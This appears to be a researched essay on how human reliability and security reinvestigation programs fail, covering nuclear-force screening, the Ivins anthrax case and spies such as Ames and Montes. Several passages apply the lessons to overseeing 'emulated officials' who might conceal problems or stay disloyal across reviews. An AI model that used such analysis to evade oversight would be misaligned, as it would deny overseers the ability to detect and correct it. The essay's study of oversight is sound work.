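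Drug abuse was the program's most common reason for removing people from 1975 to 1990. Drug testing was one of the program's few checks that didn't depend on anyone's honesty, but it could only catch the drugs it screened for. The Pentagon dropped LSD from its standard screening in 2006 because almost nobody had tested positive. That was a reasonable way to save money, but anyone who followed the rules closely could learn that the standard test would no longer detect LSD. A low rate of positive results may mean that few people want to use a drug, or that testing deters them.

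The airmen's colleagues could also have reported them, but as at Malmstrom, many of the colleagues who knew most were taking part.

These three cases alone are not a fair test of the program, because failures become public and successes, such as a commander noticing a sergeant's drinking in time, usually do not. The cases do suggest that the program was poor at detecting misconduct shared by a group. This is a serious weakness if the officials under review are emulated and might be copies of one another.

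### What the 2014 reviews found

The Malmstrom scandal led Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel to order two reviews of the whole nuclear force, one independent and one internal. The internal review remains classified, but *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, gives the unclassified findings of both. It reports that reliability programs had come to serve inspections more than commanders.

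During each inspection, teams read hundreds of personnel files and medical records to decide whether commanders and medical staff had judged each person correctly. They could fault a commander for certifying someone after, for example, a routine eye examination, even if that person had since done the job without trouble. They also cited errors unrelated to reliability, such as filling out a form in the wrong color of ink. Commanders and clinics protected themselves with extra rules. Some suspended people from nuclear duty for every off-base medical appointment, whether or not it could affect their reliability.

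The Department of Defense's independent reviewers also found that commanders suspended people for a broken finger or a sprained ankle, or during the routine five-year reinvestigation of their security clearances, even when there was no reason to doubt the clearance. On some bases, a person going to the base clinic had to hand in a badge and wait there until the clinic told the unit that nothing disqualifying had happened. One medical authority serving four sites insisted on reading the entire medical record of every new arrival, including people who had been in the program for years, which could keep them from useful work for six to eight weeks. Submarine crews had a more sensible system, but the Navy's guards and maintenance staff ashore had the same complaints as the Air Force.

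By 2014 the Pentagon's directive had dropped most of the excessive demands, but the reviewers found no commander who had told his people to stop following them. Most commanders admitted that they kept up the practices as a defense against inspectors. Garrett Harencak, an Air Force general, similarly told Air & Space Forces Magazine that people kept adding layers of oversight because they wanted to pass inspections.

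An inspector can see a missing form and will count it against the commander. A needless suspension loses the unit a day's work but is never recorded as an error. If an airman is quietly breaking down, his file won't show it until his behavior reveals it. The commander will therefore work hard to avoid missing forms, tolerate needless suspensions, and have less time to talk to the airman. When the Defense Science Board asked commanders and program staff in 2010 what worried them most, they were far more concerned about stress from work, family and money than about the side effects of medicines. But medicines leave records, so the extra rules were mostly about medicines.

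Paperwork seems to have been only a small part of the working time the program used up. In 2012 it took nearly 38,000 hours of work at Air Force bases for 12,000 airmen, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That is about three hours per airman, or the work of 20 full-time clerks. If each airman also lost two working days a year to precautionary suspensions, which is a guess, that would add 24,000 days, about five times as much time.

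The harm to the program's purpose was probably worse. If a unit suspends someone for every dental appointment, nobody can learn anything from a suspension. Commanders could also come to rely on the process instead of their own judgment, and the reviewers thought many preferred to. The reliability program eroded while it was getting stricter, unlike the weapons checks at Minot, which gradually loosened.

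Units had been reporting many of the problems in their own self-assessments. But the internal reviewers found that many senior leaders never learned what the self-assessments had concluded and so did nothing about the problems.

### Avoiding the doctor

A technician who is unwell already has a reason to keep quiet, because she could lose her certification. Suspension for every outside appointment adds another, since just seeing a therapist in town takes her off nuclear duty. Her team then has to work one person short, and her supervisor may want to know why. The people whose reports the program most needs have the strongest reason to stay silent, because the worse they expect a diagnosis to be, the more they have to lose by getting one.

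The Department of Defense's independent reviewers found some evidence that some of the most conscientious people were going without examinations and treatment they needed because they did not want to let their teams down. Their conditions were mostly ones that common sense would regard as harmless to their reliability. Other people escaped tedious alert or guard shifts by saying they were stressed, and their commanders suspended them for fear of the consequences of not doing so. Airmen called this "playing the card", and some did it in training to avoid ever serving in a nuclear unit.

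The list of suspended people would therefore have included some fit people who wanted to leave and missed some unwell people who wanted to stay. Reviewers would presumably also miss an unwell emulated official who valued her office, unless they could learn about her condition without asking her.

The reviewers based these findings on conversations at 13 Navy and Air Force sites and did not estimate how many people avoided care. Surveys of other groups suggest that avoidance can be common. In 2003 Charles Hoge, an Army psychiatrist, and his colleagues gave anonymous questionnaires to about 6,200 soldiers and Marines before or after they served in Iraq or Afghanistan. Among those whose answers suggested major depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, 23 to 40 percent had sought help, and about half thought that seeking help would harm their careers.

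Pilots are a closer comparison, since a pilot who loses his medical certificate cannot fly. William Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 3,765 American pilots, also anonymously, and reported in 2022 that 56 percent had at some time avoided health care for fear of losing the certificate. About a quarter had withheld or misstated something on a medical questionnaire. The pilots were volunteers, and those who had avoided care or withheld information may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be a good deal lower. The certificate is also civilian, not military. Still, even if the survey overstated the problem by a factor of three, nearly one pilot in five would have avoided care. A nuclear program that suspended people for ordinary appointments would have been very unlikely to have a lower rate.

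### The 2016 re-review of security staff

The Air Force soon decided to stop using the reliability program for its guards. It would instead judge them by its standard for carrying a weapon on duty, called Arming and Use of Force, which it rewrote to cover nuclear reliability. The new standard would apply to all its security forces, at both nuclear and ordinary bases. Anyone who was out of the reliability program would first have to regain eligibility for it, which gave the Air Force an unusual opportunity to look again at people the program had rejected.

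GAO reports that in early 2016 the Air Force therefore re-examined 3,167 security staff whom it had previously decertified, or disqualified at the initial assessment. It found 2,628 of them (83 percent) eligible. The other 539 had to train for a different job or leave the service.

The 83 percent figure is only weak evidence of false positives among the people the program turned away. Some of the original decisions were based on medical problems that later healed. An airman with a serious back injury in 2011 may have been rightly judged unfit that year and fit in 2016. Other decisions were based on criteria that the Pentagon had since abandoned, such as poor job performance after undergoing hypnosis. Those decisions were correct under the rules of the time, though the rules may have been bad ones. GAO does not give the number of cases of each kind, or say how many of the 3,167 people the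 program had decertified and how many it had never admitted.

The sample was also likely to produce a high pass rate because it consisted of people who were still in the Air Force's security forces in 2016. Most of those whom commanders had removed for drug trafficking or serious crimes would have left the service by then. The Air Force also had a reason to be generous, since it was short of guards qualified under both standards and lost a trained person with every failure. A proper test would have used examiners who did not know the earlier decision and who judged each person's condition as of the day of that decision.

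The re-review gives better evidence that the program was slow to correct itself. At least 2,628 people were fit for nuclear duty in 2016 but still carried an adverse decision, and in many cases nobody seems to have reconsidered it until the new standard required it. A judgment of someone's fitness can go out of date because he has recovered as well as because he has deteriorated, so a program that reviews only people in office will miss those it excluded who have since recovered.

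### The reforms and what is known of their effect

The Air Force began by rewriting its reliability manual in early 2014 to remove what bases had added. The Defense Department issued a new manual for all the services in January 2015 and a new instruction in 2016. Both rest on nine essential requirements, which underlie the current rules for certification and continuing evaluation. The new rules made the commander alone accountable for deciding who was fit. They also abolished temporary decertification, which had taken effect as soon as a commander received information that appeared disqualifying.

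By the end of 2016, 10,603 people were in the reliability program across all the services, according to GAO, and 36,464 Air Force security staff came under the new weapons standard. Because the program's later removal figures leave out most of the Air Force's guards, they are not directly comparable with those of the 1980s.

The Air Force also set up a central office, staffed by people who knew the standards, to screen many of those moving into nuclear jobs. Previously, the commanders of their old units had screened them. These commanders often had no nuclear experience and tended to be either too strict or too lax. The Air Force made missile crews' proficiency tests pass or fail, so that officers no longer needed perfect scores to get ahead.

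Inspections now come every 24 months instead of every 18. Inspectors ask staff what they would do in various situations, and Air Force inspectors read the files only if the answers show that people don't know the procedures. The Navy also reads a sample of the health records of people it has recently certified or reinstated, to see whether the new inspections work. This is sensible because an inspection that is mostly conversation could become as superficial as the ones before Minot, and a unit can learn to give good answers just as it learned to keep good files.

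There is little evidence that any of this has worked. Officials at one nuclear wing told GAO that inspectors had become less adversarial and that people felt more comfortable admitting mistakes. That would be an improvement, since the program depends on candor, but it is the opinion of officials at a single wing that had just been inspected. In 2017 the Air Force had not yet examined how well the new weapons standard was working. It was preparing a regular assessment of its nuclear force, with a first summary due that autumn.

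The Pentagon has mostly tracked its progress by counting completed recommendations. It divided the 2014 reviews' proposals into 247 tasks and had closed 77 of them by April 2017. According to GAO, it was still closing them in 2021, with nine closed in about a year and another eleven awaiting final approval. GAO also found that the workplace climate surveys the services relied on were of limited use for judging morale. Closing a task shows that someone changed a rule or bought equipment, but not whether commanders now find troubled people sooner or remove fewer healthy ones, and no published figures seem to measure either.

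Pentagon officials told GAO in 2016 that it would take 15 years, until about 2031, to carry out most of the recommendations and measure whether they had worked. An emulated official who took office in 2016 and ran at a speed factor of *k* = 5 would by then have served for 75 subjective years.

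## Bruce Ivins and reliability screening for work with dangerous pathogens

In 2001 the Defense Department had a reliability program for people who worked with nuclear weapons, but nothing as thorough for Army scientists who worked with deadly germs. One was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, a biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He had a serious psychiatric history when he arrived in 1980, and he kept his laboratory access until July 2008. By then the FBI had concluded that he had used that access to kill five people.

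### The letters and the case against Ivins

In September and October 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to two senators and several news organizations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), FBI agents and postal inspectors considered more than 1,000 possible suspects over the next seven years. In 2002 their interest in Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army laboratory in the late 1990s, became public. Investigators eventually cleared him on genetic evidence.

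The letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax, which laboratories around the world held. Some of the spores grew into colonies that looked unusual, and scientists developed tests for four of the mutations in them, then used the tests on Ames samples from many laboratories. In 2007 the investigators concluded that the spores descended from a single flask, RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and maintained. Hatfill had never had access to the rooms where it was stored.

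The investigators ruled out everyone else who could have reached the flask. They also pointed to Ivins's unusual laboratory hours just before each mailing and his fear that his life's work was failing. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when he took an overdose, and he died on July 29, 2008. He had always denied sending the letters, and no court tested the evidence.

The FBI had asked the US National Research Council to review its science. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The mutations were consistent with descent from Ivins's flask, but some might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously explored. Somebody must have grown the spores in the letters afresh at least once, so they did not come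 straight from the flask. The review committee could not tell whether the work had taken two or three days or several months, which makes Ivins's late hours harder to interpret. The committee's chair, Alice Gast, told reporters that the evidence was "not as definitive as stated" (Los Angeles Times, 2011).

Prosecutors had also argued that Ivins tried to hide his guilt by giving the FBI a false sample in April 2002. The committee found the genetic evidence for this weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. According to emptywheel, a blog critical of the investigation, journalists at McClatchy, ProPublica and Frontline found that the FBI had not been entirely open about the samples Ivins submitted.

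The committee did not examine the rest of the criminal case and took no view on anyone's guilt. Its findings weaken the evidence against Ivins without clearing him. He is probably still the most likely sender of the letters, based on the public evidence, but a jury might well have acquitted him. Even if he was innocent, his case is useful for judging fitness review, because his history should have kept him out of the laboratory.

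### What people knew about him

Before he joined the Army laboratory in December 1980, Ivins became fixated on Nancy Haigwood, a fellow researcher in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Her laboratory notebook vanished from a locked room, and an anonymous note directed her to a street mailbox to look for it. Many years later, Ivins admitted to the FBI that he had stolen it. According to the Los Angeles Times (2011), he told a psychiatrist, Naomi Heller, that he had thought through plans to kill Haigwood.

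In the months before the anthrax letters, Ivins told a friend that he had "incredible paranoid, delusional thoughts at times" and feared losing control of his behavior, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Delving into the suspect's state of mind*. In December 2001 he secretly swabbed for anthrax spores outside his secure laboratory and did not promptly report it, according to Scientific American's *A steady stream of clues pointed to Ivins during FBI anthrax investigation*. An email of June 2007, published by PBS, describes a routine of antidepressants, caffeine in the morning, and alcohol and sleeping pills at night. The investigation may have caused some of this late decline, so it is poor evidence of his condition in 2001.

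In July 2009 a federal judge authorized a panel to study Ivins's mental health and draw lessons for preventing other attacks. CBS News reported that the Justice Department had requested the study and that the nine members included psychiatrists, a toxicologist and two Red Cross officials. The chairman, Gregory Saathoff, had already consulted on the investigation, as emptywheel (2011) objected. The panel also took Ivins's guilt as established when it read his history. For both reasons, its account of his motives deserves some suspicion. Its account of who held which records is more reliable because it rests mostly on documents, and it would be just as relevant if he was innocent.

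### How the reviews missed it

The panel found that Ivins's history would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance in 1980 if the Army had known about it. Without that clearance he would have had no access to anthrax. The disqualifying information was still in his medical records at every later review.

Lake's blog post *Mar. 25, - Mar. 31, 2012 Discussions* (2012) quotes the panel's main findings. Ivins left critical facts out of his reports about himself. The investigators who checked his medical background did not pursue inconsistencies, request available records, follow up when clinicians gave incomplete answers, or interview anyone to clarify matters. Clinicians did not report significant information that they knew or could have found in a therapist's notes.

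Ivins had signed several waivers, so privacy law did not prevent his clinicians from sharing information about him, though some may have thought it did. Three of those who treated him before 2001 did not know that he had a clearance, and would have advised against it if anyone had asked.

Nobody knew all the warning signs. Heller knew about the plans to kill Haigwood, Haigwood suspected the theft, and a friend knew about the delusional thoughts. The Army, which could have removed Ivins, probably knew least about his state of mind. It did not routinely test civilian scientists for drugs or alcohol. Many of his colleagues watched him deteriorate in his final months at work, when he had a black eye from a drunken fall, but none reported it.

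Gathering the records in one place might not have been enough. The psychiatrist who treated Ivins from 2000 to 2008 recommended committing him to a hospital because he was suicidal and homicidal, yet still said he should have full access to anthrax. A clinician who has spent years helping someone return to work may find it hard to recommend taking that work away. The panel recommended that a treating clinician's opinion be considered but not be decisive, and that clinicians with no connection to the employee conduct the evaluations.

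The clearance standard was strict enough to exclude Ivins throughout, but reviewers applied it mainly to what he chose to disclose. An auditor who compared each decision with the file might have found nothing wrong. At Minot, crews had gradually stopped doing required checks, but the panel's findings on Ivins do not describe an earlier period when investigators had been more thorough.

Repeating such a review may not help much. Suppose that at each review the investigator requests the right records half the time, the clinician answers fully half the time, and whoever reads the answer acts on it half the time. One review would then catch an unfit scientist one time in eight, and ten reviews would catch him about 74 percent of the time if each started from scratch. But if the first file lists no psychiatric history and every later investigator relies on it, ten reviews may do little better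 than one.

The panel recommended requesting every record when someone first enters a reliability program. Later requests would go back five years or to the last complete review, whichever was longer. A fixed five-year limit would have excluded what Ivins told Heller by the mid-1980s.

An emulated official's records could be just as scattered. The company that runs her hardware might know that technicians had adjusted her model, and another emulation might have heard her complaints for a subjective year. A human reviewer who asked only the official would learn of either only if she mentioned it.

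### The biological reliability program

Before the letters, federal rules on dangerous pathogens mostly covered shipping. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a US government advisory body, describes the later changes in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009). A 2002 law required every laboratory that possessed select agents, the germs and toxins the government considers most dangerous, to register, and required everyone with access to them to pass a Security Risk Assessment.

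The assessment is mostly a search of federal databases for crimes, terrorist ties and immigration problems, repeated every five years. By 2009 the FBI was also checking the names of approved people about every six months. The law excludes people whom a court or similar body has formally found mentally unfit, or who have been committed to a mental institution. Ivins could see psychiatrists for decades without being excluded on those grounds, and he presumably passed the assessment, since he kept his access.

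The Army went further with a biological version of the nuclear reliability program. It was under way by 2004, when staff published an article on introducing it at a Defense Department medical laboratory. A clearance investigation looks into someone's finances, drinking, conduct, psychological condition and foreign contacts. Reliability programs can add medical examinations, reviews of complete medical records, psychological tests and random drug tests. Like the nuclear program, they rely on continuing evaluation between investigations.

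Ivins kept working under the new arrangements too. The New York Sun's *Despite Demons, Ivins Stayed At High-Security Lab* attributes this to privacy concerns, bureaucratic loopholes and the demands of the criminal investigation. He remained in the high-security laboratory until November 2007. He kept his clearance and some laboratory access until July 10, 2008, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Army Issues New Regulations on "Biological Surety"* (2008). The Army issued the new regulations on July 28, the day before he died. They list "arrogance, inflexibility, suspiciousness, hostility" and extreme moods among the traits that could disqualify someone. Commanders might lose some good scientists if they applied the list literally, but a loose reading could excuse almost anyone.

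### Whether to extend it to civilian laboratories

After Ivins's death, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether civilian laboratories should have reliability programs as well. In May 2009 the board advised against a compulsory national program. It found "little evidence" that the usual measures could identify people who would misuse pathogens.

The board examined psychological testing most closely. Experts told it that a battery of tests often detects major mental illness but is much less reliable for subtler problems. The board thought that detecting malicious intent would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. Financial checks were no better, since a graduate student and a tenured professor can have very different debts without either being a threat. No objective criteria existed for judging reliability from any of these results.

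This does not prove that testing fails, because deliberate misuse is so rare that no study could easily show whether a test predicts it. But that rarity is also a reason to expect many false positives. The New York Sun gives an estimate of 14,000 scientists working with deadly toxins. If one of them were planning an attack, a test that wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others would flag about 700 innocent people and might still miss the attacker. Even the panel that blamed Ivins did not try to build a profile of a bioterrorist, and none of its members believes that one exists, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

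The board also expected a national program to do harm. Talented young researchers could choose fields with fewer rules, and some of the work might move abroad. Almost all research on select agents was unclassified, and much of it was done at universities that relied on open exchange and foreign colleagues. Clearances took months, and most universities had no staff to run psychological screening or handle its legal problems. Strict measures could also cut select agent researchers off from other scientists, and the board feared that this isolation might make misuse more likely.

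A reliability program would also protect germs less well than it protects warheads. Most select agents occur in nature, and someone who steals a tiny sample can grow more elsewhere. The board therefore thought that even perfect security inside laboratories would only partly reduce the risk.

One of the board's other arguments is weak. Fewer than 1 percent of applicants failed the Security Risk Assessment, and the board took this as a sign that laboratories were already screening out unsuitable people. The assessment could equally be easy to pass, as it presumably was for Ivins. The board also noted that nobody had briefed it on the reliability issues in the anthrax case, so it gave its advice without studying the most relevant example.

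The board preferred engaged leaders, close teams and a culture in which people report worrying behavior. It based this mainly on how often the people it consulted mentioned these things, a lower standard of evidence than it applied to psychological tests. Some of Ivins's colleagues had worked alongside him for many years and did not report him. Still, the board was right to stress what happens after hiring. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) notes that people accused or convicted in several major terrorism and espionage cases had already passed screening.

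The Ivins panel recommended a more intrusive review than the board did, though a narrower one than a search for dangerous personalities. Anyone who wanted access would have to consent to the release of their complete medical records, and reviewers would interview their clinicians. This would probably have kept Ivins from getting access in 1980. It would also give future employees a reason to avoid treatment or say less in it, as airmen and pilots already did. Before he went to work at the Army laboratory, Ivins told Heller about his plans to kill Haigwood. If he had expected an Army reviewer to read her notes, he might have told her nothing.

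## Spies who passed reinvestigation: Ames, Hanssen and Montes

Bruce Ivins was probably already unfit for a clearance when the Army gave him one, but governments recheck clearance holders mainly to catch drift in people who were fit when first cleared. Spies are the best-documented examples because investigators review their whole careers after an arrest and publish some of what they find. Aldrich Ames of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began spying 23 years after the agency first cleared him, and Robert Hanssen began three years after he joined the FBI. Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) hired her. All three passed later reviews and kept their access until the FBI was close to arresting them.

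### What a reinvestigation checked

Federal standards issued in 1997 required reinvestigation every five years for a Top Secret clearance, every ten for Secret and every fifteen for Confidential. The clearance holder filled in a new questionnaire on subjects such as debts, arrests, drug use and foreign contacts. For a Top Secret clearance, an investigator then searched police and credit records and interviewed the holder, supervisors, colleagues and neighbors. For the lower clearances, investigators mostly searched records. The CIA also gave its employees a polygraph examination, which records breathing, pulse and sweating to look for signs of deception.

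Agencies often missed the deadlines. In 2000 GAO reported that about half a million reinvestigations of Defense Department clearance holders were overdue. If someone with a Top Secret clearance starts spying at a random point in the five-year cycle and stops after two years, there is a 40 percent chance that a review comes due while he is spying, and that review might not detect him. If a backlog stretches the interval to ten years, the chance of a review in that period drops to 20 percent.

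### Aldrich Ames

In April 1985 Ames, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations, left a note at the Soviet embassy in Washington offering information for $50,000. In June he gave the KGB the identities of more than ten people secretly working for the CIA and the FBI, several of whom the Soviets executed. He kept spying until his arrest on February 21, 1994. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) gives an unusually full account of what the CIA knew about him at each stage.

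The CIA knew of several problems with Ames before he began spying. Security officers found him drunk at two office Christmas parties in the 1970s and noted it in his security file, but apparently did not tell his supervisors. He left a briefcase of secret papers on the New York subway. In Mexico City, where he was posted from 1981, he was once too drunk after a traffic accident to answer the police. A supervisor there recommended assessing him for alcohol abuse. The assessment consisted of one counseling session, and the medical office did not ask the security office what it knew. The routine background investigation of February 1983 described him as a social drinker who became a bit enthusiastic when he overindulged. The next year the counterintelligence staff recommended moving him to a less sensitive job because he planned to marry a foreigner. The head of operations agreed, but nobody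 moved him.

Ames later blamed money for his decision to spy. His divorce had left him with more than $33,000 of debts, and he owed his former wife another $12,600. He admitted that this was "not a truly desperate situation", and many other people at the CIA must have been through worse.

Ames took his first polygraph in ten years in May 1986, a year after he started spying for the Soviet Union. He reacted to a question about whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him, and explained that his work made him worry about Soviet approaches. The examiner accepted this and passed him. When the FBI studied the charts in 1993, it concluded that his reaction had never been properly resolved and that he had also shown signs of deception about disclosing secrets.

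By 1989 the KGB had paid Ames about $1.8 million. That summer he bought a house in Arlington for $540,000 in cash, on a salary of less than $70,000. In November a colleague who knew that his wife's family was not rich reported that he was living beyond his means. The only investigator on the case found three large cash transactions, then left for two months of training. Nobody replaced him while he was away, and when he returned his managers gave him more urgent leads. He had also just spent about a year investigating another officer who lived far beyond his salary. That officer's money came from a spouse's inheritance, which may have made it easier to believe that Ames's money came from his wife's family.

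In the fall of 1990 investigators decided that Ames needed a reinvestigation and a polygraph. His next polygraph was due in 1991, so they waited for it to avoid alarming him. The background investigation, finished on April 12, 1991, was thorough. Colleagues told investigators that he drank at lunch, left his safe open, and had paid cash for a house costing more than $500,000. One said he wouldn't be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then took it back because Ames did not fit the profile. The security officer who assessed the file concluded that it had no counterintelligence implications.

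Ames took the polygraph on the day that report was finished, and the examiner had not seen it. To keep the examination looking routine, the examiners asked only the standard questions about money. Ames had prepared a notarized letter making the house look like a gift from his mother-in-law, but nobody asked him about it. The examiner found signs of deception about foreign contacts and stopped the test. Four days later Ames passed with a different examiner. The first examiner wrote in his notes that he did not think Ames was a spy but was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

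Passing reinvestigation made investigators less suspicious of Ames. In the fall of 1991, after a thinly researched report from Bogotá described his wife's family as well-off, they put the inquiry into his money on hold. They resumed it the following spring and used a financial privacy law to request his bank and credit card records. In 1990, the CIA's security office had not known it could do this. The records showed credit card bills of up to $30,000 a month and hundreds of thousands of dollars in deposits. The FBI then began the surveillance that led to his arrest, which came more than four years after a colleague's tip.

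The 1991 review of Ames collected most of the right evidence and still cleared him. Investigators had failed to gather Ivins's records, whereas the people who had the evidence on Ames did not share it with the examiner or take it seriously enough, and each could assume that someone else's check had settled the matter.

### Robert Hanssen

Hanssen spied from November 1979, with long breaks, until February 2001, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003). He was then two months from mandatory retirement. On a five-year cycle he should have had four reinvestigations in that time, but he appears to have had one, in 1996, and the FBI never gave him a polygraph. The 1996 review came during a period of about eight years when he was not passing documents to Moscow, so even a good investigator would have had to find traces of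 past spying.

The FBI had other reasons to investigate Hanssen. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about a large amount of unexplained cash in Hanssen's house. Hanssen also broke into a senior colleague's computer, saying he wanted to demonstrate its poor security, and the FBI once suspended him for manhandling a female employee. None of this led to an espionage investigation.

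Meanwhile the FBI spent years investigating the wrong man, a CIA officer named Brian Kelley, who was on forced leave for more than a year. In 2000 a former Soviet intelligence officer sold the FBI material from the KGB's file on its American source. The file included a recording of the source's voice, which agents recognized as Hanssen's. They arrested him as he left a package of documents under a footbridge in a Virginia park.

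The inspector general's staff found "serious deficiencies in nearly every aspect" of the FBI's internal security, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported, and attributed Hanssen's years of undetected spying more to the bureau's failings than to his own skill. Deseret News' *FBI faulted for not detecting spy earlier* quotes their conclusion that the defects were "the product of decades of neglect". The CIA had reviewed Ames and drawn the wrong conclusion, while the FBI mostly did not review Hanssen.

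The FBI was slow to improve. Its supervisors did not act promptly when staff raised concerns about Leandro Aragoncillo, an analyst who was sending classified documents to opposition politicians in the Philippines. The bureau investigated him aggressively only after another agency alerted it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007).

### Ana Montes

Montes was the DIA's senior analyst on Cuba and spied for Cuba for about 17 years. Herbig, a Defense Department personnel security researcher, describes her recruitment in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017). In 1984 Marta Velazquez, a fellow graduate student who was already a Cuban agent, befriended and recruited Montes. In March 1985 the two traveled secretly to Cuba on false passports and received training that included practice polygraph examinations. Montes joined the DIA later that year.

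Montes passed a reinvestigation in the early 1990s and a polygraph in 1994. In 1996 a colleague reported his suspicions of her, and a DIA investigator interviewed her and let the matter drop. Four years later the same investigator learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in the US government, and noticed that the few known details fitted Montes. The FBI watched her and collected evidence until the attacks of September 11, 2001. It then feared she would tell Cuba about American plans for a response, and arrested her ten days after the attacks.

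Montes lived modestly and spied from conviction, so she lacked the unexplained wealth that eventually exposed Ames. Her loyalties also did not change while she worked for the DIA, so a reinvestigation that compared her with her earlier file would have found her reassuringly consistent. The same would be true of an emulated official whose original already intended to betray the office when she was scanned. Every later test would match the first, and restarting her from a saved state would not help because she was disloyal in that state too.

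### When cleared people turn

The case for repeated review depends heavily on how common the Ames pattern is compared with the Montes pattern. A government should put its effort into the first examination if most spies already intend to spy when they apply for a clearance, but it has to keep reviewing cleared officials if most turn later.

Herbig collected public information on 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offenses from 1947 to 2015. When they began, 138 held a security clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. The 138 had passed at least one investigation before they started spying, but some may have already intended to spy when they were first cleared, so at most 138 turned after getting a clearance. Kendall Myers, for example, looked for a government job with access to secrets because Cuban intelligence had told him to, and became a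 State Department analyst.

People like Myers are probably a minority. At least 30 years of age when they began were 131 of the 209, whereas many people in the military and intelligence services receive their first clearance in their early twenties. Of the 207 for whom it is known, 120 volunteered to spy. Half of those who began after 1990 were 40 or older. One of them was Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer with a Top Secret clearance, who at 59 began an affair with a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student and gave her secrets about nuclear war plans and missile defense. He reported her on his disclosure forms under a man's version of her name, so a review that relied on those forms would have missed her.

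Many known spies had recently suffered a personal setback. Ames had his divorce, and Harold Nicholson, another CIA officer, blamed a bitter and expensive one. Jeffrey Charlton, a Lockheed engineer, was angry about his retirement terms and took classified documents when he left. In 2005 the Defense Department's center estimated that about a quarter of known American spies had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they decided to spy. Such crises are a weak warning sign because a great many loyal people also divorce or lose a parent in any given year. Among the spies whose marital status is known, only about 11 percent were separated or divorced when they began.

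Losing a job can be the crisis that leads someone to spy. The CIA hired Edward Lee Howard in 1981 and prepared him for a post in Moscow by telling him about its operations there. In 1983 he made damaging admissions during a polygraph examination, and the CIA abruptly fired him. He grew more bitter over the following year, and by early 1985 he was apparently selling the KGB what he remembered. The CIA was probably right to judge him unfit, but he could still do harm after he was fired. Herbig counts ten people who, like Howard, held no clearance when they began spying and drew on classified information they remembered. An emulated official might be easier to contain, since whoever controls her hardware could isolate her when she was removed, provided nobody else had a copy of her.

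The table gives how long the 209 spied, grouped by when they began.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted before passing information | 6 | 29 | 19 | 54 |
| Less than 1 year | 14 | 10 | 14 | 38 |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 23 | 16 | 22 | 61 |
| 5 years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 | 56 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

Of the 155 who passed information, 56 spied for at least five years. Any of those 56 who held a Top Secret clearance throughout should have had at least one reinvestigation while spying, if the five-year schedule applied and agencies kept to it. Many of the other 99 could have started and stopped spying between two reviews.

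### The spies nobody caught

Herbig's count of 209 known cases leaves out people who considered spying but decided against it because a review was coming. It also leaves out spies nobody has found, and Herbig acknowledges that there are undoubtedly some. We cannot calculate the share of spies that reinvestigation stops from this count, because it would be the same whether reinvestigation had deterred ten people or a thousand.

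The known cases may also be unrepresentative. Ames bought two Jaguars in three years, once left his badge and wallet at a softball field, and lent his boss a laptop full of classified files to play games on. Discreet spies are less likely to end up in the database, so it probably exaggerates how often spies give warning signs and underrepresents people like Montes. Since 1990, 68 percent of those caught received no payment, which suggests that even among known spies a search for unexplained money would often find nothing.

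The selection problem also affects trends. The share of spies who lasted at least five years fell from 37 percent in the earliest group to 18 percent in the latest, which Herbig considers heartening news for counterespionage. Some of that improvement is probably not real, because someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and successful spies take a long time to surface. Velazquez's case became public only in 2013, about 30 years after Cuba recruited her. Some people who began spying in the 1990s and 2000s may have long careers that nobody knows about yet.

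Other clearance holders had the same warning signs and never spied. When the CIA was looking for a spy in 1988, an investigator reviewed 90 employees of one office and came up with ten suspects. He reported that there were "so many problem personalities" that none of them stood out. Ames said that the operations directorate had many worse drinkers than him. The 138 people who held a clearance when they began to spy average about two a year, out of what has often been several million clearance holders. A reinvestigator could easily work a whole career without meeting a spy, and would have good reason to expect that the next person with warning signs was harmless.

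### Deterrence or reassurance

Because reinvestigation has such a poor record of finding spies, its defenders have to rely mostly on the argument that it deters them. The best direct evidence comes from Ames, who said after his arrest that he might not have started spying in April 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph the next year. He said he was "very anxious and tremendously worried" when he learned of it. Ames had an interest in blaming the system, but his account is plausible because he had gone nine years without an examination and did not expect this one.

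Nicholson's case is less encouraging, because the prospect of another polygraph did not deter him. He was a career CIA officer who knew he would face one, yet he began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994, four months after Ames's arrest had been front-page news. He failed a routine polygraph in October 1995, which led to an investigation of his travel and finances and to his arrest in November 1996. By then he had given the Russians the names of all the CIA trainees he had worked with, but the polygraph probably prevented years of further damage.

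Skeptics argue that reinvestigation mainly reassures the people who order it, and Ames's case supports this too. His pass in 1991 slowed an inquiry even though investigators already had good evidence against him. Ames also said that passing in 1986 had given him confidence and reduced his anxiety. A review that a spy passes may therefore be worse than no review, because his employers trust him more and he is less afraid of the next one. Hanssen's case is less clear, because the FBI seems to have trusted him without needing a review.

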